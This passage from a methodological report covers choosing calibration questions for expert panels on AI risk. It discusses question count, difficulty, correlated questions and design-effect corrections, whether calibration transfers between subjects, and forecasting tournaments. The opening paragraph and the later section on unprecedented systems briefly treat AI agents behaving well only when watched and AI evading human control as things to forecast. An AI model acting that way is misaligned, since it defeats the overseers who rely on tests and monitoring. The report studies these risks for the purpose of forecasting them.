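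The third question is also relevant to loss of control. Experts who think systems behave well mainly when someone is watching should predict a figure far above 6 percent, and those who think tests reveal a stable tendency should predict a figure close to 6 percent. A result near 6 percent would be only weak evidence of a stable tendency, because the agent may not have believed the notice.

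## How many questions, how difficult and how independent

An analyst who has collected usable questions still has to choose a set from them. Ten good questions can make a poor set if every expert knows the answers, or if a single event determined most of those answers.

### What ten questions can show

Ten is the usual number of calibration questions. The 45 published studies that Calleo reanalyzed used between 7 and 21, with a median of 10. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a supplement to a paper by Cooke and two colleagues, lists 49 studies since 2006. Of these, 21 used 10 questions and only 11 used at least 15, the minimum that Hanea and Nane recommend. One reason to stop at 10 is that every question takes up each expert's time, and the analyst has to find and check the answer.

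Ten questions are enough to detect gross overconfidence but not moderate overconfidence. Suppose an analyst treats a statistical accuracy score below 0.05 as a sign of poor calibration. On ten independent questions, a well-calibrated expert has about a 3 percent chance of scoring that low. The chance is about 75 percent for an expert whose 90 percent ranges contain the true value half the time, but only 30 percent for one whose ranges contain it 70 percent of the time.

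The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real fault. Dharmarathne (2020), in *Exploring the Statistical Aspects of Expert Elicited Experiments*, simulated the expert with 70 percent coverage on larger sets of questions. The power was 61 percent with 25 questions and reached 90 percent only with about 50. For a slightly less overconfident expert, reaching 90 percent took about 80 questions.

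The weights depend on the score, so the analyst also needs to know how often the better expert scores higher. If a well-calibrated expert and the overconfident expert with 70 percent coverage each answer ten questions, and their misses are unrelated, the overconfident expert scores higher about one time in four.

Small sets are still useful because many real experts make much larger errors. Only 140 of the 530 experts in the supplement's data scored above 0.05. Ten questions can identify many of the worst performers but cannot reliably rank the good ones.

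Dharmarathne also points out that a high score does not prove good calibration, because there may have been too little evidence of a fault. When the expert with 70 percent coverage was not detected as poorly calibrated on 25 questions, the average score was 0.26, which could give the expert a substantial weight. Dharmarathne proposes an equivalence test, which assumes that experts are poorly calibrated until their answers show otherwise. In the simulations, poorly calibrated experts rarely passed it. However, few panels could use such a test, because it needs at least 25 questions to work properly, and in a simpler version with one range per question, even a perfectly calibrated expert would usually fail with 100 questions.

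### How the weights change with more questions

In their cross-validation of 33 studies, Colson and Cooke also varied the share of questions that determined the weights. With a tenth of the questions, the product of scores for the performance-weighted combination was on average 1.22 times that for the equally weighted one. The ratio was 1.28 with half the questions and 1.44 with 80 percent. The weights were unstable when based on less than about 70 percent of the questions.

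However, studies with more questions did not show a larger advantage for performance weights (the correlation was 0.01). The studies had only 7 to 17 questions each, and they differed in many other ways that could hide an effect.

An earlier test by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) covered 62 studies and nearly every possible way of dividing the questions. Colson and Cooke report that performance weights had an average advantage of 2.25 in those studies and 1.32 on the same measure in the 33 newer ones. The earlier test included more studies with many questions, which may partly explain the larger advantage. But performance weights did better in about the same share of studies, 45 of 62 and 23 of 33, so the comparison is only weak evidence in favor of larger question sets.

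In a small set, a single question can change an expert's statistical accuracy score by a factor of three or more. This biases a common check, in which the analyst removes one question, recomputes the experts' weights and predicts the missing answer. Removing a question on which an expert did badly gives that expert more weight in predicting its answer. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with one expert who gives a coin an 80 percent chance of landing heads and another who gives it 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their combined probability of tails is 50 percent. If the analyst removes one toss that landed tails, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined probability of tails falls to 32 percent. This bias may explain some of the conflicting results in early tests of the classical model.

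### How much of the difference is luck

In the same 33 studies, the best expert's statistical accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Luck alone can produce gaps nearly as large, because the score falls so steeply with each miss. Suppose the experts on a panel are equally good, and each gives 90 percent ranges that contain the truth half the time. On ten questions, one of them might miss twice and another eight times. Their scores could then be 0.83 and 0.000005, a ratio of about 160,000.

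Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021), in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, examine the possibility that all such differences are temporary, which they call the Random Expert Hypothesis. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, argue that every method of combining answers that ignores performance, including equal weights, assumes this hypothesis. They test it by scrambling the panels at random. If the scrambled panels show differences as large as the real ones, luck is enough to explain the real differences.

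Cross-validation provides another test, because luck on one set of questions should not carry over to the next. When 80 percent of the questions were used to set the weights, performance weights won in 26 of 33 studies, a result with a probability of 0.001 if there were no real difference between the two methods. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the advantage came from information, so it mainly shows that experts who give narrow ranges on some questions also give them on others. It is less clear how much of an expert's statistical accuracy carries over. Performance weights had an average advantage of 1.54 in studies where the best expert scored above 0.05, compared with 1.14 in the others.

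Luck matters even more when an analyst scores experts separately in each field. Zheng and Zhang, who weighted language models by a different scoring rule, compared giving each model a separate weight for each subject with giving it one overall weight. With five questions per subject, the overall weights produced slightly more correct answers, 86.5 percent against 85.9. With fifty, the separate weights did better, 87.4 percent against 86.8. An AI risk panel with three or four questions each on capabilities, attackers and losses should probably give each expert one overall score.

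### Questions that are too easy or too surprising

The table shows the statistical accuracy score on ten questions when an expert's hits and misses are spread as evenly as possible over the bins. A miss is a true value outside the expert's 90 percent range.

| Misses | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 0.0018 |
| 7 | 0.0001 |

If everyone on the panel roughly knows the answers, nobody misses and everyone scores about 0.55. The weights then depend only on how narrow each expert's ranges are. Even a few easy questions can hide overconfidence. An expert who knows five of the ten answers and misses 30 percent of the others will average 1.5 misses, close to the one miss expected of a perfectly calibrated expert.

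A question is too hard when the true value falls outside nearly everyone's range, not merely when the answer is uncertain. Nobody may know next quarter's ransomware losses to within a factor of two, but good experts can express this with wide ranges. When questions are too hard, everyone's score is close to zero, yet one expert still gets most of the weight because only the ratios between scores count. If one expert misses six of ten questions and another misses seven, and their information scores are equal, the first gets about 95 percent of the weight because of a single question, even though neither deserves much trust.

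This happened in a study of political violence that Calleo reanalyzed. All 15 experts who answered every question scored below 0.001, but one of them received 98 percent of the weight. The cut-off did not prevent this, because the cut-off that produced the best combined score was only 0.00002. An analyst can avoid the problem by deciding in advance to use equal weights if no expert scores above 0.05. In Colson and Cooke's data, the best expert failed to reach 0.05 in seven of 33 studies.

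A pilot with three or four specialists who will not join the panel can identify both kinds of question. The testers should give percentiles, explain how they reached them, and say whether they already knew the answer. The analyst should replace a question if all the testers give very narrow ranges and recall the same published figure.

The pilot is for finding faulty questions, not for adjusting the set until the testers get nine out of ten right. The analyst should not drop every question on which all the testers' ranges contain the answer, because with three well-calibrated testers this should happen on about 73 percent of questions. If all three miss, the analyst should first look for an error in the answer, an ambiguous unit or an outdated starting value. If the question is sound, it should stay, because removing every surprise would make overconfident experts look well calibrated.

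The analyst cannot yet check answers to questions about the future but can compare the testers' medians and ranges. If these are nearly identical for a question, it probably won't separate the experts. If several testers explain that their answers to six questions all depend on whether a major new model comes out by June, those questions are closely related.

### Questions that share a cause

The statistical accuracy score assumes that the questions are independent, meaning that knowing which bin one true value falls in doesn't help predict the bins of the others. Calleo points out that few studies check this assumption. Analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years, and a single shock can push all the true values in the same direction.

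Experts can't avoid this just by being well calibrated. Suppose an expert gives correct probabilities for the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight regions. If violence rises worldwide, many of the eight true values will be above the expert's medians. Several may be above the 95th percentiles, and each of these counts as a separate miss in the score even though they all come from the same rise in violence.

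The supplement defends independence as a quality the decision maker should want in an expert. An expert who saw the first few true values fall outside their ranges might widen the later ones, and the supplement argues that a decision maker wants experts who do not need to learn from the exercise in this way. The argument has some force, since experts who foresaw the shock would have made fewer related errors. But under this standard, experts can score badly even if their ranges accurately reflected what anyone could have known.

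In simulations, Calleo placed questions at random points on a square and gave neighboring questions correlated answers. All the experts were perfectly calibrated on each individual question, so about 5 percent of them should have scored below 0.05. With the strongest dependence, the share was 14 percent for 10 questions, 25 percent for 20 and 68 percent for 100. The error grew with the number of questions because the score treated every answer as independent evidence, and correlated answers provide less. The 100-question set is almost five times as large as any in the 45 published studies, so the figures for 10 and 20 questions are a better guide to ordinary panels.

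### The design effect and its ceiling

Calleo measures the problem with a design effect, a term from survey statistics. Dependence makes the share of true values in each bin, s_k, vary more from one set of questions to another. With four bins, N questions and stated probabilities p_k, the design effect is

D = (1/3) × Σ N Var(s_k) / p_k,

where Var(s_k) is the variance of the share in bin k for a well-calibrated expert. If the questions are independent, D is 1. The effective number of questions is N / D, so 20 questions with a design effect of 2 carry as much evidence as ten independent ones.

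To calculate D, Calleo converts each true value's position in the expert's probability distribution to a position on a normal curve, and assumes that these positions are correlated between questions. If every pair of questions has the same correlation r, the design effect is approximately

D = 1 + (N − 1) × (0.27r + 0.21r² + 0.15r³ + 0.08r⁵).

Because of the first term in the parentheses, the effective number stays below 3.684 / r if every pair has a correlation of at least r, no matter how many questions the analyst adds. The table gives effective numbers for three correlations.

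| Number of questions | r = 0.1 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 20 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| 40 | 19 | 9 | 4 |
| Ceiling for any number | 37 | 15 | 7 |

With a correlation of 0.5, any number of questions is equivalent to at most about seven independent ones. This ceiling is too high because it leaves out the later terms of the formula. When every pair has a correlation of exactly 0.5, the effective number of questions stays just below five.

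### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction is to divide T, the statistic behind the score, by the design effect. Cooke's software has long had a setting, calibration power, that does the same thing, but analysts had no principled way to choose its value. Calleo also proposes a more exact correction, which simulates many sets of correlated answers for a well-calibrated expert and counts how often their T is at least as large as the real expert's.

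The correlations are hard to estimate because a single set of answers cannot fully separate an expert's bias from dependence between the questions. If most true values are above an expert's medians, the expert may habitually guess too low, or one cause may have raised all the quantities. Calleo therefore uses only the variation within the set, checking whether questions about the same region, period or type of quantity gave similar results. The method ignores any error common to all of an expert's answers, so a constant bias does not count as dependence.

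When the simulation used the true correlations, the more exact correction worked almost perfectly, rejecting 3.4 to 6.0 percent of well-calibrated experts in every setting. With estimated correlations, it rejected up to 12.9 percent. It worked less well against shocks that made all the quantities more extreme than expected, some higher and some lower, because the effect of such shocks looks just like general overconfidence.

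Calleo applied the correction to three real studies. The table's last column gives the score of the expert whose result depended most on the assumptions.

| Study | Questions | Effective number, main estimate | Effective number, other assumptions | Score before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 11 | 8 to 15 | below 0.001, then 0.047 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13 | 10 to 15 | 0.015, then 0.079 |
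| Oil and economic growth | 20 | 11 | 8 to 14 | 0.011, then 0.107 |

By the main estimate, the studies had lost between a quarter and a half of their apparent evidence. The data did not fully determine how far the dependence reached, so the result rests partly on a limit that Calleo set. The expert in the terrorism study stayed below 0.05 under some other assumptions, while the expert in the oil study was above 0.05 under every assumption tested.

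Calleo tried a range of assumed design effects on the 45 published studies. With the usual score, 75 percent of the 453 experts scored below 0.05, compared with 53 percent with a design effect of 2. The weights were more stable, because the order of the best experts rarely changed. Even so, a design effect of 1.25 moved more than 5 percent of the weight in 29 percent of the studies, and a design effect of 2 did so in 44 percent.

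Dependence also weakens the evidence from cross-validation. If an analyst splits related questions at random, the same shock affects both groups, so an expert who happened to anticipate it will do well on both. Calleo recommends keeping related questions in the same group. Colson and Cooke's 26 wins in 33 studies came from every possible 80/20 split of each study's questions, with no attempt to keep related ones together.

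### Better scores, but not a better forecast

Correcting the scores did not improve the panel's combined answer. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts with 20 calibration questions and tested their combined forecasts on 40 new quantities affected by a different shock. With strong dependence and no cut-off, the corrected weights gave forecast errors 14 and 17 percent smaller than equal weights in two kinds of panel, while the usual weights gave errors 17 and 19 percent smaller. Most of the experts whose usual scores were too low were in fact poorly calibrated, and when the usual score wrongly excluded a good expert, a better-informed one usually remained. The correction still matters for deciding whether an expert is poorly calibrated, because it makes the score a more accurate measure of the evidence.

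The cut-off made a much bigger difference. When the analyst chose it in the usual way, nearly all the weight fell on one or two of the eight experts, with or without the correction. The resulting forecasts had errors ranging from 6 percent smaller to 1 percent larger than those from equal weights. Without a cut-off, the errors were 13 to 19 percent smaller. The experts were simulated, so the result may not hold for every real panel.

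Colson and Cooke found that choosing the best cut-off considerably improved the scores in their 33 studies, but they measured the improvement on the same questions they used to choose the cut-off. An analyst should therefore also calculate the weights without a cut-off. If the two versions give very different answers to the target question, the result depends heavily on the choice of one or two experts.

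### AI progress as a shared cause

For judging calibration, benchmark scores are dependent if they tend to exceed experts' expectations together. Rising together as models improve does not alone make them dependent, because experts who expect the rise can account for it in their ranges.

The answers to different questions about AI capabilities are probably often correlated. One new model can set records on several benchmarks at once, as o3 did in programming and mathematics in December 2024. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index, which makes sense only if a good part of each score reflects a general ability. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 may be a common cause of better results on many tasks.

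The forecasting record is mixed. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly, and the result on SWE-bench Verified was well below it. In 2026, results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's long software tasks all far exceeded experts' forecasts. These cases attracted attention partly because they were surprising, so they may exaggerate the pattern. Two years are also too few to estimate a correlation, so an analyst has to assume a value, justify it and try others.

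Expert B from the earlier example, who underestimated AI progress, had counts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, with T = 12.35 and a score of 0.006. A design effect of 2, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between ten questions, halves T to about 6.2 and raises the score to about 0.10. It also raises Expert A's score from 0.83 to 0.93.

| | No correction | Design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's score | 0.83 | 0.93 |
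| B's score | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| B's weight, equal information scores | under 1 percent | 10 percent |
| B's weight, if B gives narrower ranges as before | 3 percent | 29 percent |
| Panel's probability of high cyber damage in the last case | 29 percent | 23 percent |

The correction does not show that B is a good forecaster. B may have had one bad surprise or may always underestimate AI. Ten questions about the same year's benchmarks can't show which, but questions about other years and subjects could.

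### Composing a set

An analyst gains more by adding a question whose outcome depends on a new cause than by adding one that shares a cause with questions already in the set. Suppose a set has 24 questions in equal groups, with a correlation of 0.5 between questions in the same group. The table shows the effective number of independent questions if the groups are independent, and if questions in different groups have a correlation of 0.1 because AI progress affects them all a little.

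| Groups | Independent groups | Correlation of 0.1 between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 group of 24 | 4 | – |
| 3 groups of 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 6 groups of 4 | 15 | 11 |
| 12 groups of 2 | 20 | 13 |

Twelve independent questions would provide more evidence than 24 questions in three groups, at half the cost.

The design effect also depends on whether fast progress would push the answers up or down. Fast progress raises benchmark scores but lowers other quantities, such as the price of using a model with a given ability. If it raises five of ten answers and lowers the other five, and the correlations have a strength of 0.5, Calleo's formula gives a design effect of about 1.3, compared with 2.9 when all ten move in the same direction. With the mixed set, the misses fall in both outer bins instead of collecting in one.

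A workable procedure for a panel on AI-enabled cyberattacks is as follows:

1. For each candidate question, record the type of quantity, the period it covers, and the event or trend most likely to surprise the experts.
2. Group the questions by that event or trend. Possible groups are new models' abilities, businesses' use of AI, the number of attacks, police action against criminal gangs, software repairs and insurance losses.
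3. Take two to four questions from each group, and include some that a surprise would push down as well as some that it would push up.
4. Within each group, vary the type of quantity and the period. Questions from 2023 and 2024 reduce the influence of one unusual year, but experts are more likely to remember the answers.
5. Run the pilot, replace faulty questions, and move any question to another group if the testers' explanations show that it belongs there.
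6. Before the panel meets, write down a low and a high estimate of the correlations within and between groups, and calculate the effective number for each. If the number is well below ten, look for questions with new causes.
7. Publish the effective number next to the actual one, together with the scores and weights before and after the correction.

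## Whether calibration carries over from one subject to another

Writing two dozen sound, independent questions about AI can take weeks, while an analyst could write a hundred about rivers, film history and football in a day. If calibration is a general trait, people who give well-calibrated probabilities about rivers will also do so about ransomware, and the analyst could identify them with almost any questions. But a good score on rivers is little evidence of calibration on ransomware if the skill is tied to a subject.

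If calibration is a general skill, experts should rank in roughly the same order on every subject, and the longest set of questions is the best one. If it depends on the subject, the ranking changes from one subject to another, and ten closely related questions may be more useful than a hundred distantly related ones. Colson and Cooke assume that calibration depends on the subject when they advise against almanac questions.

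Research on learning is divided on whether calibration carries over from one subject to another. Schraw (1997) and Winne and Muis (2003) found no evidence that calibration depends on the subject, and Schraw concluded that it is a general ability. Glenberg and Epstein (1987) tested people with expertise in either music or physics and found that calibration did depend on the subject. This research is mostly about how well people judge their own understanding, so it bears only indirectly on experts who give ranges for unknown quantities.

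### Three skills behind one score

Part of the disagreement comes from inconsistent use of the word "calibration". In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues warn that researchers use "calibration", "accuracy" and "overconfidence" interchangeably for different things. Answers to calibration questions depend on at least three skills: knowing the subject, knowing how much one knows, and expressing that knowledge in the required format.

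Four invented experts show how the classical model responds to each skill. They answer ten questions, all with a background range from 0 to 100. The specialist knows enough about the subject that an honest 90 percent range is about 20 points wide, and gives ranges of that width. The generalist knows much less and gives ranges 60 points wide. The overconfident specialist knows as much as the specialist but gives ranges only 8 points wide. The confused specialist also knows as much, and judges the limits of that knowledge well, but thinks the 5th and 95th percentiles should mark a range with a 50 percent chance of containing the truth. If this expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve, that range is also about 8 points wide.

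| Expert | Typical percentiles | Misses in ten | Statistical accuracy | Information | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 40, 50, 60 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 80 percent |
| Generalist | 20, 50, 80 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 16 percent |
| Overconfident specialist | 46, 50, 54 | 5 | 0.014 | 1.96 | 2 percent |
| Confused specialist | 46, 50, 54 | 5 | 0.014 | 1.96 | 2 percent |

For experts who know their limits, greater knowledge of the subject raises only the information score, so the specialist gets five times the generalist's weight. But the generalist gets about seven times the weight of the overconfident specialist, even though the overconfident specialist knows far more. The last two experts have identical scores, although one needs to learn the limits of their knowledge and the other needs a short explanation of percentiles.

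Estimates can also be close to the truth but poorly calibrated. Cooke and Goossens describe a panel of three portfolio managers and two risk analysts who estimated office rents in Dutch cities. Performance weighting gave all the weight to one portfolio manager. The medians of the equally weighted combination were slightly closer to the actual rents than this manager's. But the combination's statistical accuracy score was only 0.06, compared with 0.33 for the manager, because only 4 of the 16 true values were above its medians.

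The response format can change how overconfident the same people appear. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that experts are less overconfident when they give a range and state their confidence in it, as SaferAI's panel did, than when they give estimates for fixed percentiles. For industry specialists, who may not be familiar with percentiles, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) recommend in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* that the analyst set the intervals and the expert give a probability for each. People seem to find this easier, but Dong and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about which format captures beliefs more accurately.

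Someone who misunderstands percentiles will do badly on questions about both rivers and ransomware, so calibration scores on the two subjects will be correlated even if a sense of one's own limits doesn't carry over. This makes it harder to tell whether good calibration reflects a general trait.

### Teachers, weather forecasters and project managers

*Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) summarizes an experiment in which teachers and students at a technical training institution answered technical and general-knowledge questions. On the technical questions, the teachers scored significantly better than the students in both calibration and information. On the general-knowledge questions, neither score differed significantly between the groups.

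The teachers' higher information scores are unsurprising, since people who know more can give narrower ranges. Their better calibration is more interesting, because the students could have made up for knowing less by giving wider ranges. The teachers did not do better on general knowledge, as they should have if their better calibration came from a general trait. An analyst who weighted these people by their general-knowledge scores would have had no reason to prefer the teachers on technical matters.

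However, the experiment compared groups, and the view that calibration is a general skill is about individuals. The most careful people in each group may have done best on both sets of questions, with the teachers having an additional advantage on technical ones, and the group averages would look the same. The summary also gives no sample sizes, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference on general knowledge. It is good evidence that calibration depends partly on the subject, but not that it depends entirely on the subject.

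A Dutch study of weather forecasting shows that calibration can vary even when the people and the subject stay the same. Over six years, forecasters predicted precipitation, visibility and wind speed for five successive six-hour periods. They were much better calibrated for the first 12 hours than for later periods. Their forecasts for the later periods were only slightly less informative, so they probably did not allow enough for the extra uncertainty. Cooke and Goossens point out that the forecasters' scientific models work better over short periods, and suggest that this expertise contributes to good calibration. If so, some of a forecaster's calibration depends on the field's tools and would not carry over to a subject without them. Experts estimating the damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks, for example, have no model as well tested as those used for short-range weather forecasts.

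Differences between questions can easily look like differences between people. In another Dutch study, younger project managers judged the chances of project proposals better than their older colleagues, but a larger share of the younger managers' projects were in the Netherlands, where projects were more predictable than abroad. The same problem arises when an analyst compares one expert's record on elections with another's on AI benchmarks. Testing whether calibration carries over requires everyone to answer the same set of questions in each subject.

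### Forecasters who stay good

The best evidence for a lasting individual skill comes from forecasting tournaments. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues analyzed four years of a tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Their 150 participants ranged from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts. Together they answered 155 yes-or-no questions about world events, most of which resolved within a year.

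The researchers divided participants into groups of about ten and put the best performers from the previous year together. This group was more accurate than the others in every year that had one, although the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers did not tell its members that the group was special, so extra motivation from being called the best can't explain their results. The questions covered many countries and conflicts, so the skill was probably broader than knowledge of any one of them.

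Some of the advantage may have come from effort. Among people who answered at least 20 questions, those who wrote more comments and shared or read more background material were considerably more accurate. This correlation doesn't show that the extra work made them more accurate, but if it did, the advantage might not carry over to a panel where the same person works less hard.

Hanea and colleagues measured participants' confidence by the width of the interval each person gave around a probability. On a two-sided test, they found no significant correlation between confidence and either overall accuracy or calibration. This result doesn't necessarily apply to ranges for measurable quantities, which can be checked against outcomes.

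Data from the classical model also suggest that differences between experts are real. In *Building on Foundations* (2021), an interview, Roger Cooke cites an analysis by Lin and Bier, who found an "expert effect" that chance did not seem to explain. He also reports that performance weights beat equal weights on held-out questions in 84 percent of studies, up from 78 percent before the newest studies were included. But the held-out questions came from the same panels as the questions that set the weights, so they shared a subject and a format. These results support weighting experts by their performance on questions similar to the target questions, but do not show whether trivia would work.

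The ecological evidence is also limited to one subject. Hemming and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 58 experts to 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a particular reef would find. They conclude that weighting experts by performance can improve a panel's judgments, but that the improvement can't be guaranteed in advance. In the original study, some individuals did better than their group's combined answer, but nobody could have picked them out by their credentials or demographic data. The study doesn't show which other subjects could be used to identify them.

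The study of AI and biology by Parry and colleagues comes closer to testing forecasters across subjects. Superforecasters usually earn that title on geopolitical questions. They made up 30 of the 77 participants, so if their record on those questions had been irrelevant, about six of the 15 most accurate participants would have been superforecasters. Ten were, which would rarely happen by chance.

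So something carried over from geopolitics to biology, but it may not have been a sense of the limits of one's knowledge. Superforecasters have more practice with probabilities than most virologists, which could have helped them. So could a habit of expecting little change, which worked well in the laboratory trial.

### How strong the transfer would have to be

Hanea and colleagues report that opponents of performance weights think stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. Short sets of questions do make calibration seem to carry over less than it does, because luck on one set is unrelated to luck on the other. Psychologists correct for this using reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them.

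A simple measure of calibration is the share of an expert's 90 percent ranges that contain the truth. Suppose this share would average 60 percent across experts in the long run, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The variance between experts is then 0.15² = 0.0225. On a single question, the variance due to luck averages 0.2175, and on n questions it is 0.2175 / n. The reliability is therefore

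0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.2175 / n),

or 0.51 for ten questions. About half of the variation between experts on a typical set of calibration questions would be luck.

If the same experts answer n questions in each of two subjects, the observed correlation between their results is the true correlation multiplied by the reliability. The table shows the average observed correlation if calibration carried over completely (a true correlation of 1) or partly (0.5).

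| Questions per subject | Reliability | Observed correlation, complete transfer | Observed correlation, partial transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.40 |

With ten questions per subject, an observed correlation of 0.25 would understate transfer, because it would imply a true correlation of about 0.5. Correcting for this also magnifies any error in the observed figure, so a study needs a large sample. To have an 80 percent chance of telling partial transfer from complete transfer, it would need roughly 90 experts with ten questions per subject, or about 20 experts with 40 questions per subject.

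A feasible test of AI researchers would have twenty of them answer 40 questions about AI and 40 about other subjects, mixed at random. At five minutes per question, this would take each researcher almost seven hours. Cooke says in the interview that a one-on-one session must not exceed four hours, so each would need two sessions. If half the questions in each subject asked for percentiles and the other half for the probabilities of given intervals, the study could also show how much of the transfer comes from skill with the question format.

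Under the same assumptions, a hundred general questions are better than ten questions on the subject only if the true correlation between general and subject calibration is above about 0.75. With ten subject questions, the correlation between experts' results and their true calibration in that subject is the square root of the reliability, or 0.71. A hundred general questions have a reliability of 0.91, so the equivalent figure is 0.95 times the true correlation between general and subject calibration. With only five subject questions, the threshold drops to about 0.61.

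Neither the teacher experiment nor the tournament shows a correlation as high as 0.75. Zheng and Zhang found a similar tradeoff with language models, where separate weights for each subject helped only when there were many questions.

This comparison concerns only calibration. Experts would get a higher information score on general questions for knowing about unrelated subjects, such as rivers. An analyst who had to rely on general questions should use them only for the statistical accuracy score, and take the information score from the experts' answers to the target questions.

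### Training and screening

General questions suit training because they are plentiful, and a facilitator can reveal the answers immediately without using up scarce questions about AI. Most people start out overconfident, and practice with feedback can bring their stated probabilities closer to how often they are right. In their review of past panels, Cooke and Goossens mention anecdotal evidence that training also helps experts give narrower ranges where they know more. In the interview, Cooke says research into the best training methods would be very helpful and hopes social scientists will take it up.

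An expert who improves on trivia may not improve as much on AI. But an hour of practice is worthwhile even if it only teaches experts what a 5th percentile is, because misunderstandings about the format will then have less effect on the weights. The training has to come before the calibration questions, because otherwise the weights will reflect how experts judged before they were trained.

General questions can also show who is still having trouble. If an expert gives 90 percent ranges for ten questions and only five contain the answer, the facilitator can ask what the expert thinks the 95th percentile means. An expert who misunderstands the term will reveal that in the explanation. One who explains it correctly is more likely to be overconfident and needs more practice. Both should then try a new set of questions.

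The analyst shouldn't exclude anyone for doing poorly on trivia. In the teacher experiment, the teachers judged technical questions better than the students did, but a general-knowledge test would have been as likely to exclude a teacher as a student.

The analyst should base the weights on domain or adjacent questions. Cooke and Goossens's guide suggests a loose limit on how far these can stray from the exact field, which is that an expert can still be expected to make an educated guess.

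The general results can still help the analyst interpret a low score on AI questions. Expert B was surprised by four of ten answers about AI progress. If 18 of B's 20 ranges on general questions contained the truth, B understands percentiles, and more training in the format won't help. The low score is more likely to come from B's beliefs about AI, or from a single unexpected development that caused all four surprises.

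## Whether near-term questions test judgment about unprecedented systems

People who are well calibrated on many subjects may still be poor judges of something that has never happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the risk of human extinction as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Applied to calibration questions about AI, the doubt can be set out as an argument with three premises:

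1. Analysts know the answers to calibration questions, or soon will, so the questions are about systems like those people have already seen.
2. The most important target questions are about systems unlike any so far.
3. Skill at the first kind of question is evidence of skill at the second only if the same knowledge and reasoning produce both.

If all three are true, and nobody can show that the calibration questions require the same knowledge and reasoning as the most important targets, performance weights are no guide to expert judgment on those targets.

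### How far each premise holds

The first premise is true of settled facts but not of every prediction. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, forecasters estimated when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Systems unlike any the forecasters had seen reached that level in July 2025. But it took three years to find out how accurate the forecasts were. A panel that has to report within a year can ask only about systems slightly beyond the current ones.

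The second premise holds only for some targets, and a distant date doesn't necessarily make a target unprecedented. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, points out that it may be easier to forecast whether the United States will still be a nation in ten years than whether a particular senator will be its president. Accuracy does tend to fall as forecasts look further ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a review in which about 38 percent of technology forecasts for the next ten years were successful, compared with 14 percent of those for later dates. Everyone's accuracy may fall together, so this decline doesn't show that the best short-range forecasters lose their lead.

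Next year's damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks will mostly depend on existing trends in the number, success and cost of attacks, and near-term questions can test how well experts judge those trends. An AI system evading human control would require a new mechanism, so experts have no past values to extrapolate from. Ten years without such an event could mean that the systems were safe, or that they were not yet capable of evading control. A forecast that depends on existing trends in the near term can also depend on new mechanisms at a later date. For example, cyber damage in 2035 may depend on AI systems that choose and attack victims by themselves.

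The third premise is the hardest to test. Performance weights reduced forecast errors in Calleo's simulations, but the simulated experts were assumed to be as good on the new quantities as on the calibration questions. There is some evidence against this assumption for AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that both have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Romero describes came out on November 20, the day after the article. A good record in other fields was evidently not enough to forecast AI progress well, but this doesn't show whether people with a good record on AI also judge its long-term risks well.

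*Forecasting AI Progress* suggested checking whether people who are well calibrated on short- and medium-term forecasts are also well calibrated on long-term ones. Nobody can do this until the long-term forecasts resolve. In the meantime, researchers have compared people's short-term accuracy with their long-term beliefs.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The main comparison of this kind comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and earned rewards for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025.

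A summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
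| QuALITY, reading comprehension of long texts | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

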